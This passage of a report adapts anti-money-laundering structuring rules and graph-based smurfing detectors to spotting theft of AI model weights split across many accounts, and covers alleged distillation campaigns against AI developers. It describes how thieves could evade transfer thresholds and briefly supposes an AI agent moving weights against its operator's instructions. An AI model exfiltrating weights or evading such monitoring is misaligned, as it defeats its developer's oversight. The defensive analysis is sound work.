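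Near the border with Mexico, the Treasury has instead lowered the threshold through temporary orders, which can impose extra reporting in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025), the first of these border orders, in March 2025, required money services businesses (non-bank financial businesses such as cheque cashers and money transmitters) in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. After a legal challenge and a temporary restraining order, FinCEN replaced the March order in September 2025 with one that started at $1,000.

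The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It covers cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in listed ZIP codes in five Texas counties and three New Mexico counties, except at businesses protected by court injunctions. The ordinary rule still applies above $10,000.

Evading one of these orders is also structuring, because Congress extended section 5324 to them in 2001. But money services businesses must file SARs only on suspicious transactions of at least $2,000, or a higher amount in some cases, and the border order does not change those thresholds. If a customer splits $1,500 into two payments of $750 to avoid the $1,000 report, the total is too small to require a SAR, so FinCEN only encourages businesses to report such evasion voluntarily.

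Nationally, the pressure is to raise the thresholds. The $10,000 figure has never risen with prices, and McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) puts the equivalent of $10,000 in 1970 at nearly $80,000 in 2025. Inflation has therefore cut the threshold to about an eighth of its original value, though nobody decided to tighten the rule. In his office's *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), Barry Loudermilk, a Republican congressman from Georgia, argues that the rule now catches huge numbers of ordinary transactions.

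Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and the SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, then adjust both for inflation every five years. Independent Banker's *ICBA-supported reg relief bills advance* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 30 to 24 in January. The committee sent it to the full House in March. A Senate bill with the same $30,000 figure, the *STREAMLINE Act* (BillTrack50, 2025), has been in committee since October 2025.

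In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was also working on higher CTR and SAR thresholds that would take into account how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). As of December 2026, the CTR threshold is still $10,000.

### The invented removal under the cash rules

In the invented case, 20 accounts each move 10 GB a day for five days, and the custody rules require a report above 10 GB. Suppose each account belongs to a different employee and the developer adopts the banks' aggregation rule, with gigabytes in place of dollars.

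Each person's daily total is still only 10 GB, so nobody files a report. With a rolling seven-day total, each of the 20 people reaches 20 GB on the second day and triggers a report. By the end of that day, they have taken 400 GB in all.

The words "on behalf of" could let the developer catch the removal even sooner. If the developer knew that all 20 people were working for one buyer, it would add their transfers together and file a report at the second transfer on the first day. But a developer that already knew this would have little need for the rule.

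| What the developer adds up | First report | Removed before that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Each transfer alone | None | 1,000 GB |
| One person, one day | None | 1,000 GB |
| One person, running week | Second day | At least 200 GB |
| Everyone known to act for one buyer, one day | First day, second transfer | 10 GB |

The weekly rule has two weaknesses. One is that the thief can slow down. If k people can each move W gigabytes per period without a report, removing a checkpoint of S gigabytes takes at least S/(kW) periods. With 20 people and a limit of 10 GB, the minimum is five days under the daily rule and five weeks under the weekly one. The weekly rule therefore gives the developer about a month more to notice other signs of the theft, but doesn't prevent it.

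The weekly limit's other weakness is that it leads to reports on many honest people. If 300 accounts made the 9,900 legitimate transfers in those five days, each made 33 on average. An account with 33 transfers would exceed the 10 GB weekly limit if they averaged more than about 0.3 GB. Raising the limit to 50 GB would spare many of these accounts, but it would miss the theft, because each thief takes exactly 50 GB.

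The removal would fit the definition of structuring if the employees had split it to avoid the reports. It is less clear what the developer would have to report as suspicious. All 100 transfers are exactly at the threshold, which looks odd, but under the reasoning of the October 2025 guidance, that alone would not be enough to require a report. Employees may choose 10 GB because two shards make a convenient batch. An analyst would have a much better reason for suspicion after seeing that the 100 transfers contained all 200 shards of one checkpoint, each exactly once.

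### A draft rule for weights

A developer could adapt the cash rules in five clauses:

1. Measure each transfer as a share of the checkpoint. Report any total above 1%.
2. Add up transfers over any seven consecutive days.
3. Add together everything one person moves, through every account, device and cloud provider. Add different people's transfers together if there is reason to suspect that they are acting together or for the same recipient.
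4. Nobody may divide or time transfers to avoid a report, whatever the amounts and however many days they take.
5. Anyone who has reason to suspect a breach of clause 4 involving at least 0.5% of a checkpoint must tell the security team within 24 hours.

For the 1,000 GB checkpoint, 1% is 10 GB, the same threshold as before. A percentage works better than a fixed size because developers also train small models, and an 8 GB model could leave whole in one transfer under a fixed 10 GB threshold. The developer should count a compressed shard by the share of the checkpoint it contains, not by its compressed size. Keys are far too small to reach 1% and need a separate rule.

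The seven-day period is a compromise. A longer one would catch slower removals but also lead to more reports of legitimate work. Like the definition of structuring, clauses 4 and 5 have no time limit, so an analyst who finds a suspicious pattern spread over six months must still report it.

Clause 3 goes further than the banks' rule, which applies only when the bank knows the transactions are connected. A bank may not be able to tell that two customers are working together. A developer issues its own accounts and can require each to have a named owner, so it can reasonably be expected to add up one person's transfers without waiting for a tip. It should also combine transfers across its cloud providers, as a bank does across its branches, so that a theft split between two providers counts toward one total.

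The phrase "on behalf of" can also be applied to AI agents. If an employee directs ten agents, the agents' transfers should count toward the employee's total. The phrase doesn't clearly cover an agent that acts against its operator's instructions, because that agent isn't moving the weights on the operator's behalf. The safest approach is to add up the transfers of all running copies of that agent as if they were one person, and also count those transfers toward the operator's total.

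The border order exempts cash transactions between a money services business and a commercial bank. A developer could similarly exempt scheduled backups to registered storage from reporting, as long as it still logs them. Without this exemption, the nightly backup alone would produce a report every day.

Clause 5 sets the level for suspicion at half the reporting threshold, as the SAR rule does for banks. Both figures are percentages of the checkpoint, so a developer that lowers one can lower the other in proportion and avoid the mismatch in the border orders. In the invented case, 0.5% of the checkpoint is 5 GB, or one shard.

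The reporting deadline has to be much shorter than a bank's thirty days. In the invented example, the thieves would have had the whole checkpoint for weeks by the thirtieth day after an analyst noticed the first signs. Banks can wait that long because investigators can often still trace or seize money later, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file.

The draft should also differ from the cash rules on record keeping. FinCEN confirms that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a SAR. For weight transfers, a one-line note on each dismissal is worth the effort. Twenty analysts might each dismiss one employee's transfers for a sensible reason, and a colleague could learn only from the notes that all 20 had looked at pieces of the same checkpoint.

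A company can adopt all five clauses as internal policy and enforce clause 4 by withdrawing access or dismissing people, but only a legislature could make breaching that clause a crime. If a government also wanted to detect removals that involve several developers, it would have to name an agency to receive the reports, as FinCEN receives them from banks.

### Published thresholds and proof of purpose

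Publishing such a rule can teach thieves what to avoid. Ratzlaf, for example, learned the threshold from the casino and the banks. But the threshold would be hard to keep secret in a company where employees trigger reports in their daily work, and those employees include the insiders the rule is meant to catch.

Publishing the threshold and the ban on splitting also makes it easier to prove purpose. Ginsburg cited a case in which officials had posted notices about the duty to declare cash at the border, and the court accepted the notices as evidence that the defendant had wilfully ignored that duty. An employee who has signed a policy stating the 1% threshold and the ban can't credibly claim not to have known about them. Ratzlaf knew about the threshold, but prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew about the ban. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell customers about the ban, but it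 withdrew the proposal in 1989.

So a developer should publish the threshold and the ban together, and choose the threshold assuming that thieves know it. It need not disclose the signs its analysts look for. Banks already do something similar. The $10,000 figure is public, while FinCEN lets each bank set the details of its monitoring according to its own risks.

The objection that purpose is hard to prove is stronger. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal court data, listed only four convictions under section 5324 for fiscal year 2026 as of July. Prosecutors may have brought few cases or relied on other charges, so the number is a poor measure of how hard purpose is to prove, but it suggests that a developer should not count on convictions to deter thieves.

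Ordinary work with weights also produces plenty of innocent splitting. A researcher may copy two shards at a time because larger transfers keep failing, which does not break clause 4. Another may do it to avoid a report that means waiting two days for approval. That case is much closer to Ginsburg's shopkeeper. The researcher does not intend to steal anything but has deliberately avoided the report, and would break clause 4. A fair response might be a warning and a faster approval process, but the developer should not simply excuse the splitting, because a thief who avoids reports will not stand out if half the staff routinely do the same to save time.

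Most of the draft rule works without proof of purpose. Clauses 1 to 3 trigger a report based on the totals alone, and clause 5 requires only a reason to suspect. The developer can then pause a person's access and ask for an explanation, which takes an honest researcher an afternoon. The developer needs to prove purpose only if it wants to punish someone. The government has been less careful in enforcing the cash reporting law, and has seized money from innocent depositors because their deposits looked structured.

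Adding up transfers regardless of their purpose also helps when an intruder has hijacked an employee's account. The employee did not intend the transfers, and the developer may never identify the intruder, but the account's transfers still add up to more than 1% of the checkpoint.

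## Finding coordinated accounts in transaction networks

Clause 3 of the draft rule adds up different people's transfers only if there is reason to suspect that those people are acting together. Banks need the same kind of evidence to detect smurfing, and it comes from the payments that connect the accounts. Researchers have therefore built tools that search whole payment networks for groups of accounts whose payments suggest coordination.

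### Payments as a graph

An analyst can represent payments as a graph, in which each account is a node and each payment is an edge between two nodes. An edge can also include the payment's amount, date and direction. Two accounts are one step apart if a payment connects them directly, and two steps apart if only a third account connects them.

*GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) identifies two typical smurfing patterns. In a scatter-gather pattern, one account pays several intermediaries, who all pass the money to the same destination. In a gather-scatter pattern, many accounts pay one or a few accounts, which then pay many others. Gather-scatter is common in cryptocurrency laundering, where mixing services pool coins from many owners and redistribute them.

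The intermediaries are known as money mules. Criminals recruit some of them, often young or poor people, with promises of quick cash and hack the accounts of others, but the transaction graph looks the same in both cases.

Suppose account A sends $9,000 to each of B, C and D, and each of them forwards the money to E. A bank rule that flags transfers above $10,000 between two accounts flags none of these transfers, although $27,000 has moved from A to E. According to Deprez and colleagues, bank rules often check each pair of accounts separately. In a graph of the transfers, the three payments can be seen as one pattern, because B, C and D all connect A to E.

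### How GARG-AML scores an account

GARG-AML scores every account from −1 to 1 by how closely its surrounding network resembles pure smurfing. The basic version considers only whether accounts have transacted with each other and ignores the direction, amount and date of payments.

The method first collects the account's two-step neighbourhood, which consists of everyone it deals with directly and everyone they deal with. It then writes this neighbourhood as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per account and a 1 wherever a payment connects two accounts. The scored account comes first, followed by the accounts two steps away and then the direct counterparties. For account A in the example, the matrix is:

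| | A | E | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This order divides the matrix into blocks. Block 1, at the upper left, records payments among A and the accounts two steps away. Block 2, at the upper right, records payments between those accounts and A's direct counterparties. Block 3, at the lower right, records payments among the direct counterparties. The lower left block mirrors block 2, so the method doesn't use it. In pure smurfing, block 2 is full and the other two are empty, because the intermediaries transact with both ends of the chain but not with each other.

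GARG-AML measures the density of each block, which is the share of its cells that contain a 1. It leaves out cells whose value is certain in advance. For example, the scored account always has a link to its direct counterparties and never has one to an account two steps away. If there are n direct counterparties and m − 1 accounts two steps away, the numbers of cells left to count are:

- block 1: L1 = (m − 1)(m − 2)
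- block 2: L2 = n(m − 1)
- block 3: L3 = n(n − 1)

With D1, D2 and D3 as the densities,

score = D2 − (L1·D1 + L3·D3) / (L1 + L3).

In the example, n is 3 and m is 2. Block 1 has no cells left to count. Block 2 has three cells, for E's links to B, C and D. All three contain a 1, so D2 is 1. Block 3 has six cells, all 0. The score is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible.

Suppose B and C also pay each other. Their link fills two of the six cells in block 3, one in B's row and one in C's, so D3 is 1/3 and A's score falls to 2/3. By comparison, an ordinary account scores −0.06 in a small random network that Deprez and colleagues use as an illustration. Its counterparties have few contacts in common, and the accounts two steps away often deal with each other.

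In the original five-account pattern, the intermediaries also score 1. B deals directly with A and E. C and D are two steps from B, and each deals with both A and E, so block 2 is full again. Sorting accounts by score would put the whole group at the top of the list.

Deprez and colleagues also built a version that accounts for the direction of payments and divides the matrix into nine blocks. This version did worse in most tests, even though it uses more information. It works for the sender's position but gives B, an intermediary, a score of only 0 or 0.18, depending on how the blocks are averaged. Most accounts in a smurfing scheme are intermediaries, so the directed score misses most of the group.

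A few very busy accounts, such as utility companies, would make some neighbourhoods too large to process. GARG-AML therefore first divides the network into communities of closely connected accounts and deletes the payments between communities. In one test dataset, this removed 4% of the scatter-gather payments but 57% of the gather-scatter ones. So in practice the method is better suited to finding scatter-gather, even though the formula works for both.

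### GARG-AML's results

Deprez and colleagues first tested the method on 66 random networks in which they had planted smurfing patterns with two to ten intermediaries. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen guilty account above a randomly chosen innocent one, which is 50% for random guessing.

The basic score's average AUC was 87.5% when the planted pattern had no connection to the rest of the network. It was 75.5% when new intermediaries linked two existing accounts, and 40.5%, worse than random guessing, when existing accounts acted as the intermediaries. Existing accounts have ordinary payments, which make the pattern harder to detect. An employee's account at an AI developer resembles the hardest case, existing accounts acting as intermediaries, because it also has a history of legitimate work.

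Deprez and colleagues then used payment data that IBM researchers had simulated. One dataset, HI-Small, has about 5.1 million transactions among 515,000 accounts. Its labels mark individual transactions as laundering, so the team had to decide when to call an account a launderer. At a cut-off of more than 10% of an account's transactions, 0.445% of accounts count as launderers.

If every score above 0.5 triggers an alarm, GARG-AML's precision on these accounts is 0.6%. About 994 of every 1,000 alarms are false, and picking accounts at random would do almost as well. The score is more useful as one input to a model that has learned from labelled examples:

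| Method | AUC | Launderers among the 1,000 top-ranked accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | About 4 |
| GARG-AML score | 61.2% | 16 |
| Score with a decision tree | 63.6% | 163 |
| Score with boosted trees | 77.2% | 135 |
| Neural network, number of counterparties only | 77.5% | 40 |
| Neural network, with amounts and other details | 96.8% | 717 |

The decision tree, which also uses the scores of an account's neighbours, reached a precision of 51.5%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of launderers detected, was only 0.043, so it must have detected about 2% of them. The neural network, GraphSAGE, did much better once it had details such as the amounts sent and received. Deprez and colleagues suggest that these details may provide much of the signal even without the graph.

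GARG-AML ranks accounts better when they do little besides laundering. Its AUC rose to 81.7% when only accounts with at least 90% laundering activity were counted as launderers. But only about 67 accounts meet that cut-off, so few that the 1,000 top-ranked accounts included just one of them. The main argument for the score is that it needs no labelled examples and an investigator can see exactly which payments produced it.

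Deprez and colleagues acknowledge that the method allows for only one layer of intermediaries. They argue that extra layers add fees and increase the risk that someone runs off with the money, so a search for one layer still covers much ordinary smurfing. A single score can also miss more complicated schemes. Because the method doesn't use transaction dates, they suggest calculating scores over shorter periods and comparing them.

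### Amounts, time limits and pattern counts

Unlike GARG-AML, FlowScope (Li et al., 2020) uses transaction amounts. According to Deprez and colleagues, it compares the money entering and leaving each intermediary account and searches for dense groups whose intermediaries keep almost nothing. A person who receives $9,000 and spends it on rent and food over a month differs from one who forwards $9,000 to the same destination as ten other people, even if both accounts end the month empty.

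In the IBM tests, FlowScope did no better than chance, but it could flag at most 90 of the 515,000 accounts because it returned only three groups, each limited to ten senders, ten intermediaries and ten receivers. In the random networks, every payment had the same value, which removed the information FlowScope is designed to use. It still beat the basic GARG-AML score where existing accounts acted as intermediaries, with an AUC of 59.6% against 40.5%. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well FlowScope would work in a bank that ran it without these limits.

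Starnini and colleagues (2021) added a time limit, searching only for smurfing patterns whose payments fall within a set period. This excludes accounts that happened to deal with the same people years apart. They started with a bank's data on 18 million accounts and cut it down to 21,000. According to Deprez and colleagues, Starnini's team reported only how long the search took, so its precision can't be compared with GARG-AML's. Choosing the period involves the same compromise as the seven-day total in the draft rule.

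A more flexible approach is to classify each transaction using counts of the patterns it belongs to. *Blazing AML* (Ye, Laxman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, BlazingAML, that counts how many scatter-gather patterns, cycles and other shapes include each transaction. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses these counts to estimate whether the transaction is laundering.

To find scatter-gather patterns, BlazingAML lists the accounts that one account pays and the accounts that pay another, then looks for accounts on both lists. The analyst does not have to specify the number of intermediaries or the order of the payments. A search for fixed patterns has to treat each order as a separate case, and a pattern with three intermediaries has six payments, which can occur in 720 orders. BlazingAML can instead require only that all the payments fall within a certain period, or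 that each intermediary receives money before forwarding it.

BlazingAML produces the same counts as an earlier IBM system, the Graph Feature Preprocessor, so it is equally accurate. Ye and colleagues report that it is 210 times faster on ordinary processors (CPUs) and 333 times faster on graphics processors. The CPU gain depends on the pattern and is about 220 times for scatter-gather, 127 times for cycles and 11 times for simple fans. This speed lets a bank repeat the search as payments arrive, which matters if the money will be gone in a few days.

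In the test on HI-Small, 558 of the system's 589 alarms were correct, a precision of about 95%. It missed 1,239 laundering transactions, 69% of the total. This balance of few false alarms and many missed transactions is very different from GARG-AML's. The two precision figures are not directly comparable, though, because BlazingAML classifies transactions rather than accounts and was trained on labelled laundering from the same simulation. Few AI developers will have a collection of past weight thefts to train on.

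### Why honest accounts form the same patterns

A scatter-gather pattern combines a fan-out, in which one account pays many others, with a fan-in, in which many accounts pay one. An employer paying its staff creates a fan-out, and a shop taking payments from customers creates a fan-in. Ye and colleagues note that both shapes are common in legitimate accounts and not suspicious in themselves.

In the HI-Small dataset, where laundering is relatively frequent, adding fan counts to the classifier raised its F1 score from 11.1 to 23.2 out of 100. In the LI-Small dataset, where laundering is rarer, the same counts lowered the score from 10.1 to 8.1. The score reached 18.4 only when the classifier also used cycles, complete scatter-gather patterns and each account's total number of payments.

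Innocent payments can also form a complete pattern. Suppose an employer pays three employees, who all shop at the same supermarket. If the data contain only these payments, the employer gets a GARG-AML score of 1, just like account A. If each employee also pays a different landlord, four accounts are two steps away from the employer and only six of the 12 cells in block 2 contain a 1, so the score falls to 0.5. The employees' varied spending distinguishes the employer from the launderer, so the method works best when the data include all of it.

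A bank can reduce such false alarms by removing obvious businesses first. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, removed accounts with very many transactions or counterparties, assuming these were usually legitimate businesses. When Deprez and colleagues deleted the 100 busiest accounts from HI-Small, they lost none of the scatter-gather or gather-scatter payments but 13% of all laundering transactions. A bank looking only for smurfing would therefore miss little by using the filter, at least in simulated data. A bank also looking for other schemes would need to check the removed accounts separately.

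Another risk is guilt by association, which Tariq and colleagues warn against. An innocent person can be two steps away from a launderer in the graph because both use the same supermarket. An account's position is a reason to look at its payments, which in most cases will have an ordinary explanation. Reviewing these cases is a large part of what banks spend on monitoring.

### What simulated payments cannot show

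Most published tests use simulated payments because banks rarely release real payment data. Tariq and colleagues had access to data from some of Europe's largest banks but used public datasets for their paper. They say that publishing results on real laundering cases is risky, and that describing a bank's rules could help launderers evade those rules.

The IBM simulator labels its laundering transactions with eight patterns, including scatter-gather and gather-scatter. A detector designed to find these patterns can do well because its designers and the simulator's had the same idea of what laundering looks like. A good score shows that the detector recognises the patterns, but not how often real criminals use them. The simulator also produces laundering that fits none of the eight patterns. This accounts for 38% of laundering transactions in HI-Small and 81% in the much larger LI-Large dataset,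 where GARG-AML's precision at the 10% cut-off was only 0.3%.

The simulated period may also be too short. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that HI-Small covers 18 days. The paper's neural network reached an F1 score of 68.4 on it, well above BlazingAML's 46.6, but no result on 18 days of data can show whether a detector would notice a scheme spread over six months. Real launderers may also change their methods when a bank installs a new detector, which simulated ones don't do.

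In real data, nobody has a complete list of the guilty accounts. *Anomaly Detection in Cross-Country Money Transfer Temporal Networks* (Vilella, Capozzi Lupi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes more than 80 million international transfers from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It notes that bank staff who report a suspicion receive, at best, partial and very late feedback on whether they were right, so the team had no verified cases against which to calculate precision. Their method tracks each account's importance in the network over time and ranks the most abrupt changes for experts to examine, rather than searching for a known pattern.

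Tariq and colleagues also tested their method on real payments from Libra Internet Bank. The top-ranked 1% of 385,100 accounts included 79% of those labelled as alerts and 96% of those labelled as reports. This is a strong result for reproducing the existing labels, but it doesn't measure how many launderers nobody had reported.

### What one bank can see

A bank sees a payment only if at least one of its own customers sends or receives it. In the five-account example, suppose A banks with one bank, B, C and D with a second, and E with a third. The first bank sees A pay three people, the third sees three people pay E, and only the second sees the whole pattern. The first bank's data contain no accounts two steps away from A, so block 2 has no cells to count and GARG-AML cannot calculate a meaningful score.

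Deprez and colleagues measured how much of the network banks cannot see. The largest simulated bank in HI-Small, with 2,639 customers, could see on average only 7% of its customers' two-step neighbourhoods. The 50 largest banks together could see 42%. Real banking is usually less fragmented than this simulation, where the median bank has four customers, but the example shows how quickly two-step neighbourhoods extend beyond one institution.

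The experiment could not confirm that detection improves greatly when banks pool their data. For the 50 banks' customers, with a cut-off of 10%, GARG-AML's AUC was about 67% whether it used the pooled data or the entire network. For the largest bank alone, GARG-AML did no better than guessing even with the entire network, at least in the test with enough guilty accounts to be informative, so limiting the data could not have lowered its score much.

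An AI developer can see more of its own network than a bank can see of a transaction network, unless several cloud providers each keep a separate log. In that case, the developer would have to combine the logs before building a graph of shards, accounts and devices.

### Analysis across two institutions

Banks cannot freely share their customers' payment data with one another, for legal, commercial and privacy reasons. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong et al., 2025) introduces a way for two institutions to find scatter-gather patterns that cross between them without exchanging their transaction graphs.

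The method uses payments from one institution to the other, which both can see. For each of its accounts, the first institution follows the money outward and lists the cross-institution payments it reaches. The second works backward from each of its accounts and lists the cross-institution payments that lead there. If an account at the first institution and an account at the second have nearly the same list, the first account may be the source of a laundering scheme and the second its destination. The method excludes lists with fewer than a minimum number of payments, set between four and seven depending on the experiment.

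Comparing every list with every other would take too long and reveal too much, so the institutions compare short fingerprints. MinHash produces fingerprints that match with a probability equal to the similarity of the two lists. Similarity here is the number of payments that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct payments across the two. The first institution stores its fingerprints in Bloom filters, compact tables that show whether an item is probably present without listing the contents. The second institution then checks its fingerprints against the filters.

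To reduce accidental matches, the method combines several fingerprints into a band and requires the whole band to match. If two lists have similarity s, each band contains r fingerprints and there are K bands, the probability that at least one band matches is

1 − (1 − s^r)^K.

With four fingerprints per band and 100 bands, two lists match about 92% of the time if their similarity is 0.4 and about 1% of the time if it is 0.1. But an institution compares each list with millions of others, so even a 1% chance produces many false matches. Tian and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which estimates the similarity from the number of bands that match.

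The team tested this version on real payments from the Chinese platform Alipay and from E-Commerce Bank. After cleaning, the data covered about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions. The team randomly sampled 100 of the groups the method had detected and checked which accounts had been reported as illegal. In 59 groups, more than half the accounts were illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and the team judged the remaining two not to be laundering.

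Precision is therefore 59% if a correct alarm requires a mostly illicit group, and 98% if one illicit account is enough. The second standard is very generous, because a large group could include one known illicit account by chance. Tian and colleagues kept the total number of detected groups confidential and did not estimate how many schemes the method missed. They also found that real laundering groups were much more complex than the textbook pattern, often combining fans, cycles and other shapes.

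This is nevertheless some of the best available evidence that institutions can find shared laundering groups without merging their records. The study involved only two institutions and past data, with live use left for future work. The institutions also have to share some information, namely which fingerprints match, so that both can identify the suspicious accounts. Tariq and colleagues consider heavier privacy tools, such as computing directly on encrypted data, not mature enough for large-scale use, and conclude that single-bank detection still needs to improve.

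### Many accounts used to copy a model's behaviour

The closest documented case in AI involves customer accounts that collected a model's answers, not its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

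That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. As in smurfing, the scale becomes clear only after someone links the accounts. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, so the figures come from Anthropic alone. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

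The US government later supported these accusations. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". MeriTalk reports that the advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that since at least late 2024, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of interactions.

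The advisory also alleges that the companies used sophisticated systems to route requests across different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Each American developer therefore has the same problem as a single bank, since it can see only the requests that reach its own models. Its logs also don't show where the answers are collected, so the fan-in's central node is missing from a graph of its customers. The developer has to infer that accounts are connected from what they have in common.

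The accounts in the distillation campaigns received text rather than weights, and whoever trains on that text gets a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities. The answers also have no fixed total or list of parts to check against, as the shards of a checkpoint do. The campaigns still show that organisations will run thousands of coordinated accounts to get something valuable out of an AI company, and that a developer can link such accounts after the fact.

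## What false alarms cost banks and would cost an AI developer

Someone usually has to decide whether an alert points to a real problem, whatever method produced it. Banks review alerts on a huge scale, and most of their reviews end without a report to the authorities. An AI developer would have fewer transfers to check but also far fewer thefts to find, so most of its alarms would be false too.

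### How many alerts become reports

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, covers 19 large US banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that recorded alerts by type, 18% of alerts concerned structuring.

Vendors and researchers often say that more than 95% of bank alerts are false. The survey is the best available support for that number, because if each SAR came from one alert, 96% of the alerts led to no SAR. But it covers one year at large banks whose trade group lobbies for lighter rules. The 96% figure is also imprecise. Several alerts can lead to a single SAR, so more than 4% of alerts may have been useful, though some SARs start with a tip from a bank employee instead of an alert, which would lower that share.

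In the survey, about 96% of alerts at large US banks did not lead to a SAR. This doesn't establish how many alerts were false, since a reviewer may close an alert about a real launderer or file a SAR about an innocent customer. The figure relates to precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate activity that triggers an alert, would be far lower than 96%.

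The Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated from a later survey of 15 large banks that they spend 21.41 staff hours for each SAR filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. The higher figure includes time spent on alerts that never become SARs. FinCEN had acknowledged in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) that it lacked the data to estimate the cost of some steps before filing. At 25 alerts per SAR, 21.41 hours is about 50 minutes per alert, but this figure is rough because it combines two surveys from different years.

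### How many reports investigators use

Among the banks that kept track, police and other agencies followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs). If that share held for all 640,000 SARs, roughly one in 625 alerts led investigators to contact a bank. Investigators use SARs more often than this, because they can also read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

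According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. The 5.4% excludes reports that some agencies download into their own systems, but it may include reports nobody read, because an agency can open up to 5,000 in one batch.

Investigators value cash reports more than these figures suggest. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called them important to their work, although about 90% said they could have used SARs instead. Officials also told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid cash reports, which makes them easier to catch for structuring. Institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities a year on SARs from 2019 to 2023. A size threshold for weights could also make thieves easier to catch,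 because a thief who splits a checkpoint leaves more log entries.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million SARs, up from about 2.75 million SARs in calendar year 2019. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of new investigations by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began with a bank report of some kind. But in 88.6% of all new investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one report. Investigators therefore use the reports mostly to learn about people they already suspect.

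*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the year's reports started only about 275 IRS investigations. Its inputs give about 308, because the lower figure leaves out cases that began with something other than a SAR. Both figures cover only new cases at one agency. FinCEN links SARs or cash reports to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime, but doesn't say how many of those began with a report.

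Banks have reasons to file too many suspicious activity reports (SARs). Greg Baer, a bank lobbyist, argued before a Senate committee in 2018 that examiners judge banks by what they can count, such as alerts and SARs, without knowing which ones helped to solve crimes (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). FinCEN now wants banks to be able to spend less effort on lower risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026), and FinCEN's October 2025 guidance on structuring reports is consistent with that. But Richards, an expert interviewed by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to produce more SARs, though not necessarily better ones.

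### Tests of better detectors

Raising the thresholds is the simplest way to reduce the number of reports. FinCEN's analysis, cited by GAO, found that doubling both thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports in 2018 by 65% but their suspicious activity reports by only 21%. Higher thresholds also discard some useful reports, so researchers have tried to rank alerts by how likely they are to matter. *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) reviewed 33 studies of compliance technology and concluded that replacing rules with machine learning is still mostly an aspiration.

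In *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) trained a model on transactions from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They used three groups of transactions: ordinary ones that nobody had investigated, ones that staff had investigated and cleared, and ones that the bank had reported to the authorities. The model uses the parties' backgrounds and past behaviour to estimate the probability that a new transaction should be reported. It outperformed the bank's existing system.

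The team also found that leaving cleared alerts out of the training data, a common practice, could make the model worse. A developer should therefore keep a record of its own cleared alerts, so that a model can be trained on examples of legitimate work that looks suspicious. The team's model learned to predict what DNB would report, so it may repeat the bank's mistakes. The result from Libra Internet Bank has the same limitation.

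The Alipay study also used real payments, whereas BlazingAML's high precision was measured on synthetic data. Neither kind of test shows what precision a developer could expect for weight transfers, but the real-data tests at least include the messy behaviour of actual customers.

### Seizures from people with lawful money

A false alarm does more harm when an agency acts on a pattern before asking for an explanation. Under US law, the government can seize structured money through civil forfeiture without convicting the owner. The IRS used this power in hundreds of cases between 2012 and 2014.

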